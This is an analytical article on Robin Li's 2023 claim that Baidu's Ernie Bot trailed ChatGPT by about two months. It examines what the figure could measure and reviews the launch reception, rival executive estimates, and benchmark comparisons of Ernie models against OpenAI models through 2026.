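# Robin Li's 2023 claim that Baidu's Ernie Bot was about two months behind ChatGPT

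## What did Robin Li say, and what did the two months measure?

Ernie Bot (文心一言, Wenxin Yiyan) is a chatbot from Baidu, the company behind China's largest search engine. Baidu opened it to invited testers on 16 March 2023 as a rival to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. By early April, Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, had said that Ernie Bot was about two months behind ChatGPT. What that number measures depends on which version of ChatGPT Li meant and how one decides that two chatbots are equally good.

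Ernie Bot and ChatGPT both run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at first on a model from its GPT-3.5 family. The service attracted 100 million users in January, according to The China Project's *Baidu launches Ernie Bot amid ChatGPT hype*. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and gave ChatGPT's paying subscribers access to it. Baidu launched Ernie Bot two days later.

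Baidu's natural language department dates from 2010 and its first Ernie model from 2019, according to a Chinese press profile that Zhang translated in *Countdown to ERNIE* (2023) two days before the launch. Caixin's *China’s AI Charge Part 1* (2023) recounts that Li personally led the effort to match ChatGPT, that the chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, was in charge of carrying it out, and that Baidu became the first of China's technology giants to field a challenger. In February Baidu said it had almost finished internal testing, according to The Standard's *Baidu unveils ChatGPT rival Ernie Bot*.

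Observers disagreed about how much of the work on conversation predated ChatGPT. A Chinese technology blogger writing as "Boss Fei", whom Zhang also translated, argued that Baidu had trained Ernie mainly to draw pictures, then rushed to train it on chat material before the March launch. Boss Fei inferred this from the products Baidu had shown. If that is right, Baidu developed much of what made Ernie Bot a rival to ChatGPT in the three and a half months between the two releases.

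### The wording and its source

The English version of the claim is second-hand. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?*, an article on the chatbot's first weeks, quoted Li as having recently suggested that the gap was "maybe two months at most". By its own account, the article appeared a week after the open letter in which Elon Musk and thousands of others called for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter was published on 22 March 2023, so Li must have spoken between the launch and, at the latest, the first days of April. The article does not name the occasion, but its source list includes an interview with Li by the Chinese business news site 36Kr, whose title translates roughly as "Don't reinvent the wheel, AI's tenfold opportunity lies elsewhere". That interview is the most likely source, because Li later said that the figure came from an interview.

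In a speech to Baidu staff on the evening of 4 May 2023, seven weeks after Ernie Bot's launch, Li recalled having put its gap with ChatGPT at "about two months" (大约是两个月). The Chinese text is in a transcript from Tencent (腾讯), *李彦宏内部讲话* (2023).

The two wordings differ slightly, because "about" allows for a gap of more than two months and "at most" doesn't. The Chinese wording deserves more trust because it is Li's own account in his own language, though he was quoting himself some weeks later to an audience he wanted to motivate.

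Most of the speech was about other things, which help explain why Li raised the number. He began with Baidu's 2013 bid for a small team made up of the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his doctoral students, one of whom, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI. Some Chinese commentators held that by losing the bid, Baidu had missed its chance to build ChatGPT first. Li replied that Google had paid over 40 million dollars more than Baidu offered and had not built it first either. He also claimed that Baidu had produced a rival to ChatGPT before Google, Meta and Amazon did, and credited the company's work at every layer from chips to applications. He said that in a little over a month of invited testing, Ernie Bot had gone through four major technical upgrades and the cost of running its model had dropped to a tenth. According to figures he cited, the United States had 34% of the world's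 computing power and China had 33%. He warned that this near-parity guaranteed nothing, because a company can buy computing power but has to develop its own ability to innovate.

Li then told his staff that people had taken the two-month remark somewhat out of context, because he had immediately added that what mattered was how long Baidu would need to close the gap, not the figure itself. Baidu might do so soon or never, depending on its effort, its execution and how well it seized its opportunities. He said that whether its strategy, talent, organisation and culture could adapt was a matter of life and death.

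The rest of the speech was about habits of mind. Li said that none of Baidu's forty thousand people was a native of the AI era, and he offered himself as an example. He had found his first web browser inefficient next to a command line and the screen of his first iPhone too small. He changed his mind about phones only when he saw young children pick up the touchscreen, and he then resolved that Baidu's search traffic from phones should overtake that from PCs within two years.

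In May, Li still took the two-month gap as his premise, but he objected to people quoting it without the sentence that followed. If his recollection is accurate, he had distinguished from the start between the size of the gap and the time it would take to close.

### Three meanings of two months

Taken at face value, the remark means that Ernie Bot was as good as ChatGPT had been two months earlier. On this reading, the two months measure a lag, the time between ChatGPT reaching a level of ability and Ernie Bot reaching the same level.

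Ernie Bot appeared on 16 March 2023, about three and a half months (106 days) after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. If it had only equalled the original ChatGPT, it would have been 106 days behind. Two months before Ernie Bot's release was 16 January, when ChatGPT had been public for 47 days and OpenAI had already begun to update it. Li's claim was therefore bolder than it sounds, because it implies that Baidu had already passed the original ChatGPT and matched a later version.

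The matching date is slightly uncertain. It could be as late as the beginning of February if the two months are counted back from the interview instead of the launch, and Ernie Bot was changing in those weeks. The two months also measure the lag between public releases. Both companies had working versions before they showed them to anyone outside, so the lag between their laboratories may have been longer or shorter. Still, a tester with an invitation to Ernie Bot and answers saved from ChatGPT in January could have begun checking Li's claim the day he made it.

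"Two months behind" can also sound like a forecast, namely that Baidu would draw level in two months. This is catch-up time, and it depends on how fast both companies are moving. Suppose, for simplicity, that each company's model improves at a steady rate, and that Baidu's improves *r* times as fast as OpenAI's. With a lag of two months today, the time Baidu needs to draw level is

2 ÷ (*r* − 1) months.

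Baidu would close a two-month lag in two months only if it moved exactly twice as fast as OpenAI. At one and a half times OpenAI's speed, it would take four months, and at a tenth faster, twenty. At equal speed, Baidu would never catch up, and the lag would stay at two months. Li's "perhaps soon, perhaps never" fairly describes this range.

The China Project suggested that a six-month pause of the kind demanded in the open letter might be all Baidu needed to catch up, though no such pause followed. On the same simple assumptions, six months would have been more than enough, because if OpenAI stood still and Baidu advanced at OpenAI's former pace, Baidu would close a two-month lag in two months.

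If the two-month figure was a forecast, it could not have been checked until sometime between mid-May and early June 2023. Li had rejected that interpretation by 4 May.

Steady improvement describes March 2023 poorly in any case, because GPT-4 had just raised the standard for comparison. Late that month, "ChatGPT" could mean the free service, which ran on GPT-3.5, or the paid one, which offered GPT-4. Li himself had mentioned GPT-4 at the launch. *文心一言,一场中国男足式的发布会* (牧歌, 2023) reports him saying that matching ChatGPT, or even GPT-4, was a high bar, and that he still found many imperfections in his own testing. Some who heard the two-month figure could therefore conceivably have taken it as the gap with GPT-4.

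The two months could not have been a measured lag behind GPT-4, which had been public for only two days on 16 March and about three weeks in the first days of April. If Ernie Bot had matched GPT-4 at launch, the lag would have been two days. Otherwise, the lag was still growing, and its final length would stay unknown until Baidu caught up. "Two months behind GPT-4" could only have been another forecast, that Baidu would reach GPT-4's level by about 14 May. Li did later say that Baidu's model had caught up with GPT-4, a claim that Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) covered in October, seven months after GPT-4's release.

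### Level by what test?

Only the lag behind an earlier ChatGPT gives a number that anyone could have checked at once. Checking whether Ernie Bot in March matched ChatGPT in January means giving both the same tasks and judging their answers, and the choice of tasks can change the result.

The size of the lag depends on the task tested, as one early user's trial shows. In a post on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, summarised by The China Project, the user thought Ernie Bot was even better than GPT-3.5 at mathematics but still rudimentary at helping with computer code. On this user's tests, Ernie Bot had no lag behind the January version of ChatGPT in mathematics, but it may have trailed the November version in code. The user gave Ernie Bot 65 out of 100 overall and GPT-4 90. Converting that difference into months would require dated marks on the same test for each successive version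 of ChatGPT, to find when ChatGPT first passed 65.

The language of the test also matters. Before the launch, Li had described Ernie to investors as "a very localized LLM [large language model] for the Chinese market", in a remark that Zhang reproduced. A test in Chinese on Chinese subjects might therefore have shown a smaller gap than a test in English. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Zhang's translations, was sceptical of this advantage. He objected that ChatGPT was very good at Chinese even though OpenAI had trained it with little human feedback in Mandarin.

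Baidu could have been more specific, as it had been able to cite a specific result for an earlier model. According to the press profile in Zhang's collection, the 2019 Ernie model was the first to pass ninety points on GLUE, a public benchmark, or fixed set of tasks, for comparing how well models understand English. Anyone could look up the tasks and rival models' scores. Li is not known to have named a benchmark, a panel of judges or a version of ChatGPT for the two-month claim, and his speech in May added none. Most people could not run their own test either, because Baidu did not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August 2023.

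## How was the claim received in China and abroad?

People had begun to form opinions of Ernie Bot before Li gave the two-month figure, based on a launch that went badly. *Baidu unveils China's answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* (Feng and Pan, 2023) describes a talk of about 30 minutes at Baidu's Beijing headquarters on 16 March, which Baidu also broadcast online. Li showed slides and recordings of the chatbot at work instead of using it live on stage.

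In the recordings, Ernie Bot named a company, wrote a 600-word business newsletter and composed a poem on a Chinese idiom, according to Taylor (2023) in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*. It did no computer programming, as 赵 (2023) pointed out in *“文心一言”发布，国内厂商距离复现 ChatGPT 有多远？*, a research note from the Chinese brokerage Huaxi Securities.

Li admitted that the chatbot was "not perfect yet" and said Baidu was launching it because the market demanded it. In the English version that Taylor quoted, he also called Ernie Bot "close to ChatGPT or even ChatGPT-4". His Chinese remark about the high bar, which 牧歌 reported, is more modest, because its verb, 对标, means to use something as a benchmark. If these are two versions of the same sentence, readers abroad saw Baidu's goal presented as something it had nearly achieved.

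Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% during the speech and closed 6.4% down, cutting its market value by about $3 billion. Many of the roughly two million viewers on the social media app WeChat wrote "That's it?" at the end, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shares Rise On Positive Ernie AI Reviews*. The most popular joke online, as 牧歌 retold it, was that Baidu could rescue its share price only by announcing that the Li on stage had been Ernie Bot in disguise. 牧歌 compared the event to watching China's men's football team, which nobody expects to win but which still loses in disappointing ways.

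Much of this criticism was about the recordings. Luo Yonghao, a Chinese technology celebrity, argued that the world's leading companies demonstrate their products live and accept the risk of mistakes. OpenAI had done so with GPT-4 two days earlier, but Feng and Pan noted that Microsoft and Google had also avoided live demonstrations of their chatbots. Recorded demonstrations are poor evidence of how far one model trails another, though they may show a lack of confidence.

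The next day the shares rose 13.8%, to about 6.5% above their pre-launch price, according to *Baidu Shares Recover As Users Line Up to Test ChatGPT-Like Ernie Bot* (Liu, 2023). Bloomberg's *Baidu Soars After ERNIE Gets Thumbs-Up From Analysts After Test-Run* (2023) put the rise at more than 14% and attributed it to approval from brokerages that had tried the chatbot. The Edge Singapore reported that Bank of America analysts asked it for advice, analysis, a paper and pictures, and said they were satisfied, but warned that their sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. Citigroup's analysts found that it could answer most of their complicated or absurd questions.

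Demand from businesses also helped. More than 30,000 companies applied to test the service within two hours of the presentation, according to CNN's *Baidu stock rebounds after falling sharply in wake of ChatGPT-style bot demo*.

Investors were valuing Baidu on its prospects, mostly in China, a market OpenAI did not serve. Jennifer Zhu Scott, a venture capital investor in Hong Kong, gave a similar explanation for the recovery in Baidu's share price in The Decoder's *Between censorship and innovation* (2023). She said Ernie Bot hadn't wowed anyone but was "probably good enough for the Chinese market", which could be true even if it was a year behind ChatGPT rather than two months.

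### What the first testers found

Users with invitation codes began posting comparisons within hours. The technology blogger Chapingjun, who had more than 2.4 million followers on Weibo, compared Ernie Bot with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Baptista and Xue (2023), in *Baidu's Hong Kong shares rebound as users test ChatGPT-like Ernie bot*, quoted the blogger as finding a "definite gap" that was "not insanely big", with Ernie Bot ahead on certain questions. The comparison was harder than it looks because, as 赵 noted, Bing already used GPT-4.

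Another blogger, Web3SkyCity, gave Ernie Bot and GPT-4 famous lines by William Shakespeare and Robert Frost to translate. Ernie Bot did better from English into Chinese, while GPT-4 did better from Chinese into English. The news portal Sina found that Ernie Bot could give the next day's weather and ChatGPT could not, but that ChatGPT was better at supplying knowledge and writing code. Both tests appear in Feng (2023), *Baidu’s ChatGPT alternative gets positive reviews for handling of Chinese translations*.

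The Zhihu user who rated Ernie Bot well below GPT-4 said it was fast, at times faster than GPT-4, and could remember earlier parts of a conversation, according to The China Project. But its answers were often clunky. Professionals who spoke to Liu were harsher about its conversational ability and compared the two chatbots to children, one of whom could walk while the other was just learning to crawl.

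The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared the two chatbots on politics, economics and celebrities in a test that Feng described in *ChatGPT vs Ernie Bot*. Ernie Bot did better on recent events, and ChatGPT did better on Chinese politics. The journalists questioned ChatGPT in English and Ernie Bot in Chinese, so they could not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the language.

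Ernie Bot's lead on current information probably came more from Baidu's search technology than from its language model. ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021, so it would have failed the weather question in both January and March. Sina and the Zhihu user both found Ernie Bot weak at coding, however.

赵 considered Ernie Bot level with "GPT3" on some problems but weak in logic, understanding context and long conversations. "GPT3" could mean the 2020 model GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which 赵 elsewhere treated as the current version of GPT-3. The note also recommended Baidu's shares, so its author had little reason to rate the chatbot poorly.

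These trials give Li some support, especially the Zhihu user's verdict on mathematics. But testing the two-month claim required comparing Ernie Bot with ChatGPT's answers from January, and no tester is known to have done that. Several testers used GPT-4 or Bing instead, and Ernie Bot could lose to either and still be only two months behind an earlier ChatGPT.

### Censorship, data and Baidu's head start

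Western coverage focused on what Ernie Bot would not discuss. The Decoder reported that when Reuters journalists asked it about President Xi Jinping, the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Uighur minority, it proposed changing the subject more than a dozen times. In the *South China Morning Post*'s test, Ernie Bot replied that it had not yet learned how to answer whether China is a democratic nation, while ChatGPT answered that China holds local elections but is not considered democratic by international standards.

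Baidu would not have removed refusals of this kind with two more months of work, so they are not a lag, but they could still have slowed its progress. Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher at Harvard University, said that nobody knows how to train a model on most of the internet without its learning basic facts. Baidu therefore had to restrict the training data or filter the answers, and a coarse filter also blocks harmless requests. The China Project added that a company that cannot let the public test its model loses a major way to improve it, which OpenAI had through ChatGPT's users.

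Another worry was the supply of Chinese text. Much of China's online material sits inside separate apps, where web crawlers cannot reach it. A Peking University professor cited by The China Project said English made up 60.4% of the content of the world's top ten million websites and Chinese 1.4%.

赵 thought the shortage of Chinese text was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, because a model can learn from English and still answer well in Chinese. When OpenAI trained a model on people's ratings of its answers, nearly all of them in English, its Chinese also improved markedly. If 赵 is right, the shortage held Baidu back less than the limits on public testing did.

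Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies emerging technologies, gave the best argument in Baidu's favour. He told The China Project that Baidu had worked on language models for several years, and that much of what a company learns about training them efficiently is tacit knowledge, which a newcomer lacks. He was comparing Baidu with its Chinese competitors, not with OpenAI.

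Caixin reported that Baidu had a head start over China's other technology giants, which supports his claim. However, a smaller Chinese chatbot, ChatYuan, had appeared before Ernie Bot, though its service was suspended within days.

### Reactions to the two-month figure

Almost all of these judgements concern the launch or the chatbot, and reactions to the two-month figure are scarce in English. The China Project is one of the few outlets that quoted the figure. Its writer did not dispute it but described a significant lag behind GPT-4 in the same article.

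The Tencent transcript records Li complaining in May that people had quoted him out of context. This suggests that the two-month figure had spread further in China, but he named no critics, and the transcript's headline used his other remark, that Baidu might catch up soon or never. The closest thing to a public reply came from other Chinese technology executives, who estimated the gap in years.

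### Rival estimates from Chinese executives

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology, spoke first. He said at a government-hosted forum on 25 March 2023 that Chinese language models were two to three years behind GPT-4 (China Banking News, 2023). He meant this as encouragement, since he saw no technical barrier that China could not overcome.

At the end of the month, Zhou wrote on Weibo that China was two years away from "where GPT-4 currently is", as Jiang reported in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. Zhou had a stake in the comparison because his company was building its own chatbot. It gave several wrong answers on stage in late March, and a long national lag made those errors easier to excuse.

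Zhou's estimate of two or three years and Li's of two months describe different gaps. Li compared Ernie Bot with ChatGPT. Zhou forecast when Chinese models would reach GPT-4's March 2023 level, and his estimate implies a date between March 2025 and March 2026. Both could be right if GPT-4 was much harder to match than the original ChatGPT.

The 104 days between OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 understate how far apart the two targets were. 赵 noted that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT that Baidu set out to match was never OpenAI's best model. If Ernie Bot fell short of GPT-4 when Ernie Bot launched, Baidu was at least six and a half months behind OpenAI's laboratory, however close it had come to the public ChatGPT. Zhou and Li disagree only if Li meant his launch-day comparison with GPT-4 literally.

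On 10 April 2023, Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search company Sogou, announced a new company, Baichuan Intelligence, which he wanted to make China's OpenAI. TMTPost (2023) reported that he expected to catch up with ChatGPT within the year but to need at least two years, and probably three, to catch GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Wang gave one estimate in months and another in years on the same day, though part of the longer estimate concerned GPT-5, which did not yet exist and whose abilities nobody could know. He was also about to seek more investment, and with this forecast he was promising backers an early result and giving them a reason to keep investing.

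By June, Zhou had become more optimistic. When he launched his company's latest chatbot on the 13th, he said that Chinese models were already on a par with GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination", according to Lv (2023) in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*. The original ChatGPT had been released six and a half months earlier, so if Zhou was right, China's lag behind it had been no longer than that. Li's figure implied that Baidu had reached that level by mid-March. Zhou did not say when Chinese models had matched GPT-3.5, so his date could be up to three months later than Li's or the same.

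Zhou gave his next estimate in November 2023, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. The headline of Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023) credits the estimate to "industry insiders", but the article attributes it only to Zhou. He had again changed his point of comparison, this time from GPT-4 to OpenAI as a company, which had just released an improved model, GPT-4 Turbo.

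At the same conference, a vice president of iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, said the company aimed to match GPT-4 in most respects in the first half of 2024. Meeting that goal would have put it 9.5 to 15.5 months behind GPT-4, much less than the two to three years Zhou had predicted in March.

In February 2024, a week after OpenAI presented its video generator Sora, Zhou said that China could narrow the gap with the United States within one or two years. He thought that building a general model better than GPT-4 would be hard for the moment, but that Chinese companies might beat it in specialised fields. He also told Global Times (*Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, 2024) that he had always insisted on admitting the gap, because people who believe they are far ahead will not learn how to catch up.

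## Did Baidu's own models catch up?

Zhou and Wang had given their estimates without test results. On 27 June 2023, Baidu used test results to claim that a new model, Ernie 3.5, had surpassed ChatGPT in overall ability and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language skills. It cited tests by China Science Daily, a state-run newspaper, according to *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* in the *South China Morning Post*. Li had said a day earlier that the model's performance had improved by more than 50% since March. That figure compares Ernie only with its own earlier version, so it doesn't show how close Ernie was to ChatGPT.

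The newspaper used three benchmarks. AGIEval has 8,062 questions from exams written for people, such as university entrance and lawyers' qualifying exams, some in Chinese and some in English. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects. The third covered the sciences and humanities and came from a group of American universities, a description that fits MMLU, a widely used set of 15,908 questions in English.

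Ernie 3.5 beat both ChatGPT and GPT-4 on C-Eval and on the Chinese part of AGIEval, according to IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests*. On the English part of AGIEval it beat ChatGPT but not GPT-4, and on the American test it trailed both. Baidu's claim to have passed ChatGPT "overall" therefore depended on how much weight one gave to the Chinese-language results.

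Chinese exams favour a Chinese model because many of the questions concern Chinese law, history and literature, and a model trained on more Chinese text has seen more of that material. Old exam questions also circulate online and can end up in the training text, in which case a high score partly reflects memory. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2024) had experts rewrite exam questions for this reason when they built *AC-EVAL*, a later Chinese benchmark. From mid-May 2023, anyone could download C-Eval's questions without the answers, so a company had six weeks to practise on them, although there is no evidence that Baidu did.

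Language can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's models had often come first on earlier Chinese benchmarks, including C-Eval. Beating GPT-4 on Chinese benchmarks was either a real achievement or the result of targeted preparation. Business Standard's *China's Baidu claims its AI model Ernie beats ChatGPT in multiple metrics* (2023) reported that Ernie 3.5 was still open only to invited testers, so few outsiders could find out which it was.

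Other favourable results that summer also came from institutions close to the state or reached the public through Baidu. A research institute of Xinhua, the state news agency, put 300 questions to the main Chinese chatbots and ranked Ernie Bot first. On the part it called IQ, Ernie Bot beat ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 version but trailed GPT-4, according to Chen's *Chinese tech giant Baidu's Ernie Bot tops the ranking of Chinese AI* (12 June). A team at Tsinghua University's journalism school compared seven models and also placed Ernie Bot first among the Chinese ones. Baidu Tech Salon advertised that result as a win over ChatGPT and a tie with GPT-4 in *Tsinghua University Report Ranks Baidu Wenxin Yiyan First*.

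### Academic tests of Ernie 3.5

The most useful comparison from 2023 is *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which gave 17 models 683 requests in Chinese of the kind people make to chatbots. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 against a reference answer that people had checked. The scores below are for Ernie 3.5 and the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's two models.

| Requests in the test by Liu and colleagues | Ernie 3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
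|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.14 | 6.08 | 7.53 |
| Chinese language and culture | 7.60 | 5.81 | 6.93 |
| Writing | 7.56 | 7.03 | 7.93 |
| Role play | 6.83 | 7.28 | 7.51 |
| Logical reasoning | 5.27 | 5.02 | 7.37 |
| Mathematics | 5.03 | 5.68 | 7.56 |

Overall, Ernie 3.5 was level with GPT-3.5 and far below GPT-4. It scored highest of the 17 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on Chinese language and culture. It scored below GPT-3.5 in mathematics, although the Zhihu user had rated Ernie Bot above GPT-3.5 in that subject in the spring.

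Ernie's 0.06-point lead over GPT-3.5 is too small to mean anything, and the method may have produced it. To make the test harder, the researchers discarded the half of their requests that GPT-3.5 and two Chinese chatbots answered best. Ernie was not one of the two, so this put GPT-3.5 at a disadvantage relative to Ernie. On the other hand, GPT-4 both drafted the reference answers and marked the replies, which may have helped OpenAI's models. Several of the researchers also worked for Zhipu, a Chinese competitor of Baidu whose best model scored 6.24.

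Zeng, Xue and colleagues (2023) obtained a worse result for Baidu in *Evaluating the Generation Capabilities of Large Chinese Language Models*. They asked 19 models 11,000 questions that required written answers, on subjects from medicine to accountancy. Ernie Bot came eighth with a score of 32.04, behind six other Chinese models and GPT-4, which scored 37.89.

Except in mathematics, 70% of this score depended on how much of an answer's wording matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks. The researchers also did not include GPT-3.5, so their ranking is better evidence of how crowded the Chinese field had become than of the gap with ChatGPT.

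### Ernie 4.0 and the claim to equal GPT-4

On 17 October 2023, Li presented Ernie 4.0 in Beijing and said it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". This time he used the chatbot live. Fortune reported that he asked it about buying property, gave it mathematics problems and had it write a novel about martial arts in the ancient world. By then Ernie Bot had 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT.

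The demonstration was live, which addressed the complaint about March's recordings, but Li still chose the questions. "In any respect" is also an unusually strong claim, because a single weak subject would refute it.

In a March 2024 interview on Chinese state television, Li himself said that Ernie was "a little bit behind" GPT in understanding English because Baidu had trained it on less English text, according to TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology. His main point was that Ernie 4.0 was better than GPT at Chinese. His example was Qinyuanchun, a classical verse form with a fixed number of characters in each line. He said that if GPT were asked for a poem in this form, it would be "totally confused" about whether the first line should have four or five characters.

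Wei and colleagues had tested something similar a month earlier. Between 5 and 10 February 2024, they ran 17 models on their benchmark of 3,245 multiple-choice questions about ancient Chinese texts and history. Ernie 4.0 came first with 70.7% correct, compared with 56.2% for GPT-4 and 44.7% for GPT-3.5. On the long-text questions, which included some about poems, Ernie 4.0 led GPT-4 by 19 points.

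The models answered multiple-choice questions and did not have to compose anything, so the result supports Li's general point more than his example. It is also weak evidence about Baidu in particular, because eight Chinese models beat GPT-4 on this test, including a fairly small one that Alibaba let anyone download, and Zhipu's best model finished less than half a point behind Ernie 4.0.

Computer science is a fairer test because its content is much the same in any language. On the Chinese version of *CS-Bench*, a benchmark published in June 2024, Ernie 4.0 beat GPT-4 and came close to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. Ernie 3.5 scored slightly below GPT-4. OpenAI's models scored lower in Chinese than in English, so the result shows that Ernie 4.0 had passed GPT-4 for someone working in Chinese, but not whether it had done so in English.

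A Tsinghua University research centre and a state-backed laboratory ranked Baidu and Zhipu highest among Chinese developers in 2024, but found "obvious gaps" between Chinese models and the best foreign ones in writing code and carrying out tasks in realistic settings, according to the *South China Morning Post*. Coding had also been the weak point in Ernie Bot's first trials a year earlier.

### Losing the lead in China

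Li told the television interviewer that he was not angry about unfavourable comparisons with ChatGPT, which had drawn scorn on Chinese social media. He hoped to change people's minds within a year. Opinion of Chinese AI did improve in that year, but mostly other companies benefited. The start-up Moonshot won users with Kimi, a chatbot that could read very long documents. By the end of 2024, Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, was the most used chatbot in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and within weeks Baidu was adding it to its search engine.

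Baidu's priorities are part of the explanation. In the same March 2024 interview, Li called constantly launching new language models "repetitive labor" and said that only applications create direct value. He later told Campbell (2026), in *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, that he had been urging people to focus on applications since early 2023. This may have been sensible business advice, but it is a poor way to stay ahead in developing models. The applications were not yet bringing in much revenue either. In the last quarter of 2023, AI models and Ernie Bot contributed 656 million yuan (about $91.5 million), which TechNode put at 1.9% of Baidu's total.

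Baidu had also kept its models closed. Li had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba published their models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run a model, so developers could try the models without paying or asking permission.

Baidu changed course in 2025. On 16 March, two years to the day after Ernie Bot's launch, it released Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, Ernie X1, and made the chatbot free. Baidu said that X1 performed as well as DeepSeek's R1 at half the price, now using a Chinese model as its standard instead of an American one. In June it published the weights of Ernie 4.5. Li conceded to Campbell that opening a model brings it more attention, but he still didn't consider openness the key to creating value.

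A ranking from that August suggests how far Baidu's reputation had slipped since it shared the top of Tsinghua's list about sixteen months earlier. In *大语言模型推理能力榜*, Jiang Zhenhui, Lu Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models' reasoning in Chinese at the University of Hong Kong. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro came first and OpenAI's new GPT-5 second. Their summary also names DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 among the leading Chinese models, but does not mention Ernie.

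### Parity claims in 2025 and a change of emphasis

In September 2025, Baidu was still claiming to match the best American models, saying in a statement carried by Stockwatch (2025) that Ernie X1.1 was on a par with GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 had come out on 7 August, so Baidu was in effect claiming a lag of about one month, half of what Li had claimed in 2023.

Ernie 5.0 followed two months later, and Baidu (2025) described it as a single model for text, images, audio and video. Baidu's slides at its annual conference on 13 November showed a preview version matching or beating GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering questions about images and reading documents and charts, according to *Baidu unveils proprietary ERNIE 5 beating GPT-5 performance on charts*. For reasoning in text, Baidu claimed only to have closed the gap in English and to lead in Chinese. VentureBeat noted that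 Baidu had released neither the raw scores nor full details of the tests, and that nobody outside the company had yet confirmed the results.

Even if this claim is taken at face value, Baidu had matched models that were about to be replaced. Google released Gemini 3 five days after the conference. Baidu did not formally release Ernie 5.0 until 22 January 2026 (Zheng, 2026, *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*), when GPT-5 was five and a half months old.

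Li was more modest in conversation than on the slides. He told Campbell on the sidelines of the same conference that China was probably a few years behind the United States on chips but "not that far behind on the model level", and that Baidu probably could not match what Google and OpenAI invested in training. He said Baidu had not tried to make Ernie 5.0 good at everything, but had trained it for the products it cared about, such as search and the computer-generated presenters who sell goods in live video. He mentioned that the model had been rated first for creative writing, a skill those presenters' scripts depend on. Such a model could be the best available for Baidu's purposes and still trail the leading models overall.

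Baidu's models of late 2026 fit that description. On 6 November, Baidu published the weights of Ernie 5.5 Flash Base, which has 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 2.4 trillion for Ernie 5.0. A version trained further for coding and office work followed on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu demonstrated it turning architectural references into an editable 3D model and planning camera moves for a film. Baidu made this version free to download on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Neither article mentions any claim that the model matches an American one.

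At that year's conference, on 12 November, Baidu introduced one model for fast answers in its search engine and another for facial expressions in video. Li said the company would also keep investing in a more advanced general model, according to China Science Daily, which had tested Ernie 3.5. By then Alibaba was the main supplier of language models to Chinese businesses. The research firm IDC estimated that Alibaba held 46.6% of the market for models that customers use over the internet, the business news outlet Yicai reported in October 2026.

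### Dating the match

The test results give rough dates for when Ernie Bot reached its first two targets, if a match in Chinese is enough. These are the latest possible dates, because Ernie Bot may have reached each target before it was tested.

The state-linked tests indicate that Baidu had matched the ChatGPT of early 2023 by June of that year. That is a lag of at most seven months from the original ChatGPT's release, or a little over five from the mid-January version implied by Li's remark. For readers who trust only the academic comparison, the evidence dates from November 2023, when Liu and colleagues published it. In English, Ernie 3.5 was ahead of ChatGPT on one exam-based test in June and behind it on another.

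Ernie Bot reached GPT-4's level in Chinese between Ernie 4.0's release in October 2023 and the publication of *CS-Bench* in June 2024, a lag of seven to fifteen months. By Li's own account, it had not caught up in English by March 2024.

Matching the best American model was harder, because better ones kept replacing it. If Li was right about Ernie 4.0, Baidu matched OpenAI's best public model for 20 days, from 17 October 2023 until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo. In June 2024, GPT-4o was ahead of Ernie 4.0 on computer science questions in Chinese. Baidu's later claims about GPT-5 would mean a lag of one to three months, but they are based on the company's own tests.

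## How far have the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier?

By 2025 several Chinese companies had overtaken Baidu, so Ernie's results no longer showed how close China was to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by roughly four to eight months in the first half of 2026. Later estimates vary more and rest on weaker evidence.

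### From scores to months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers models released years apart, so it can be used to measure a lag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

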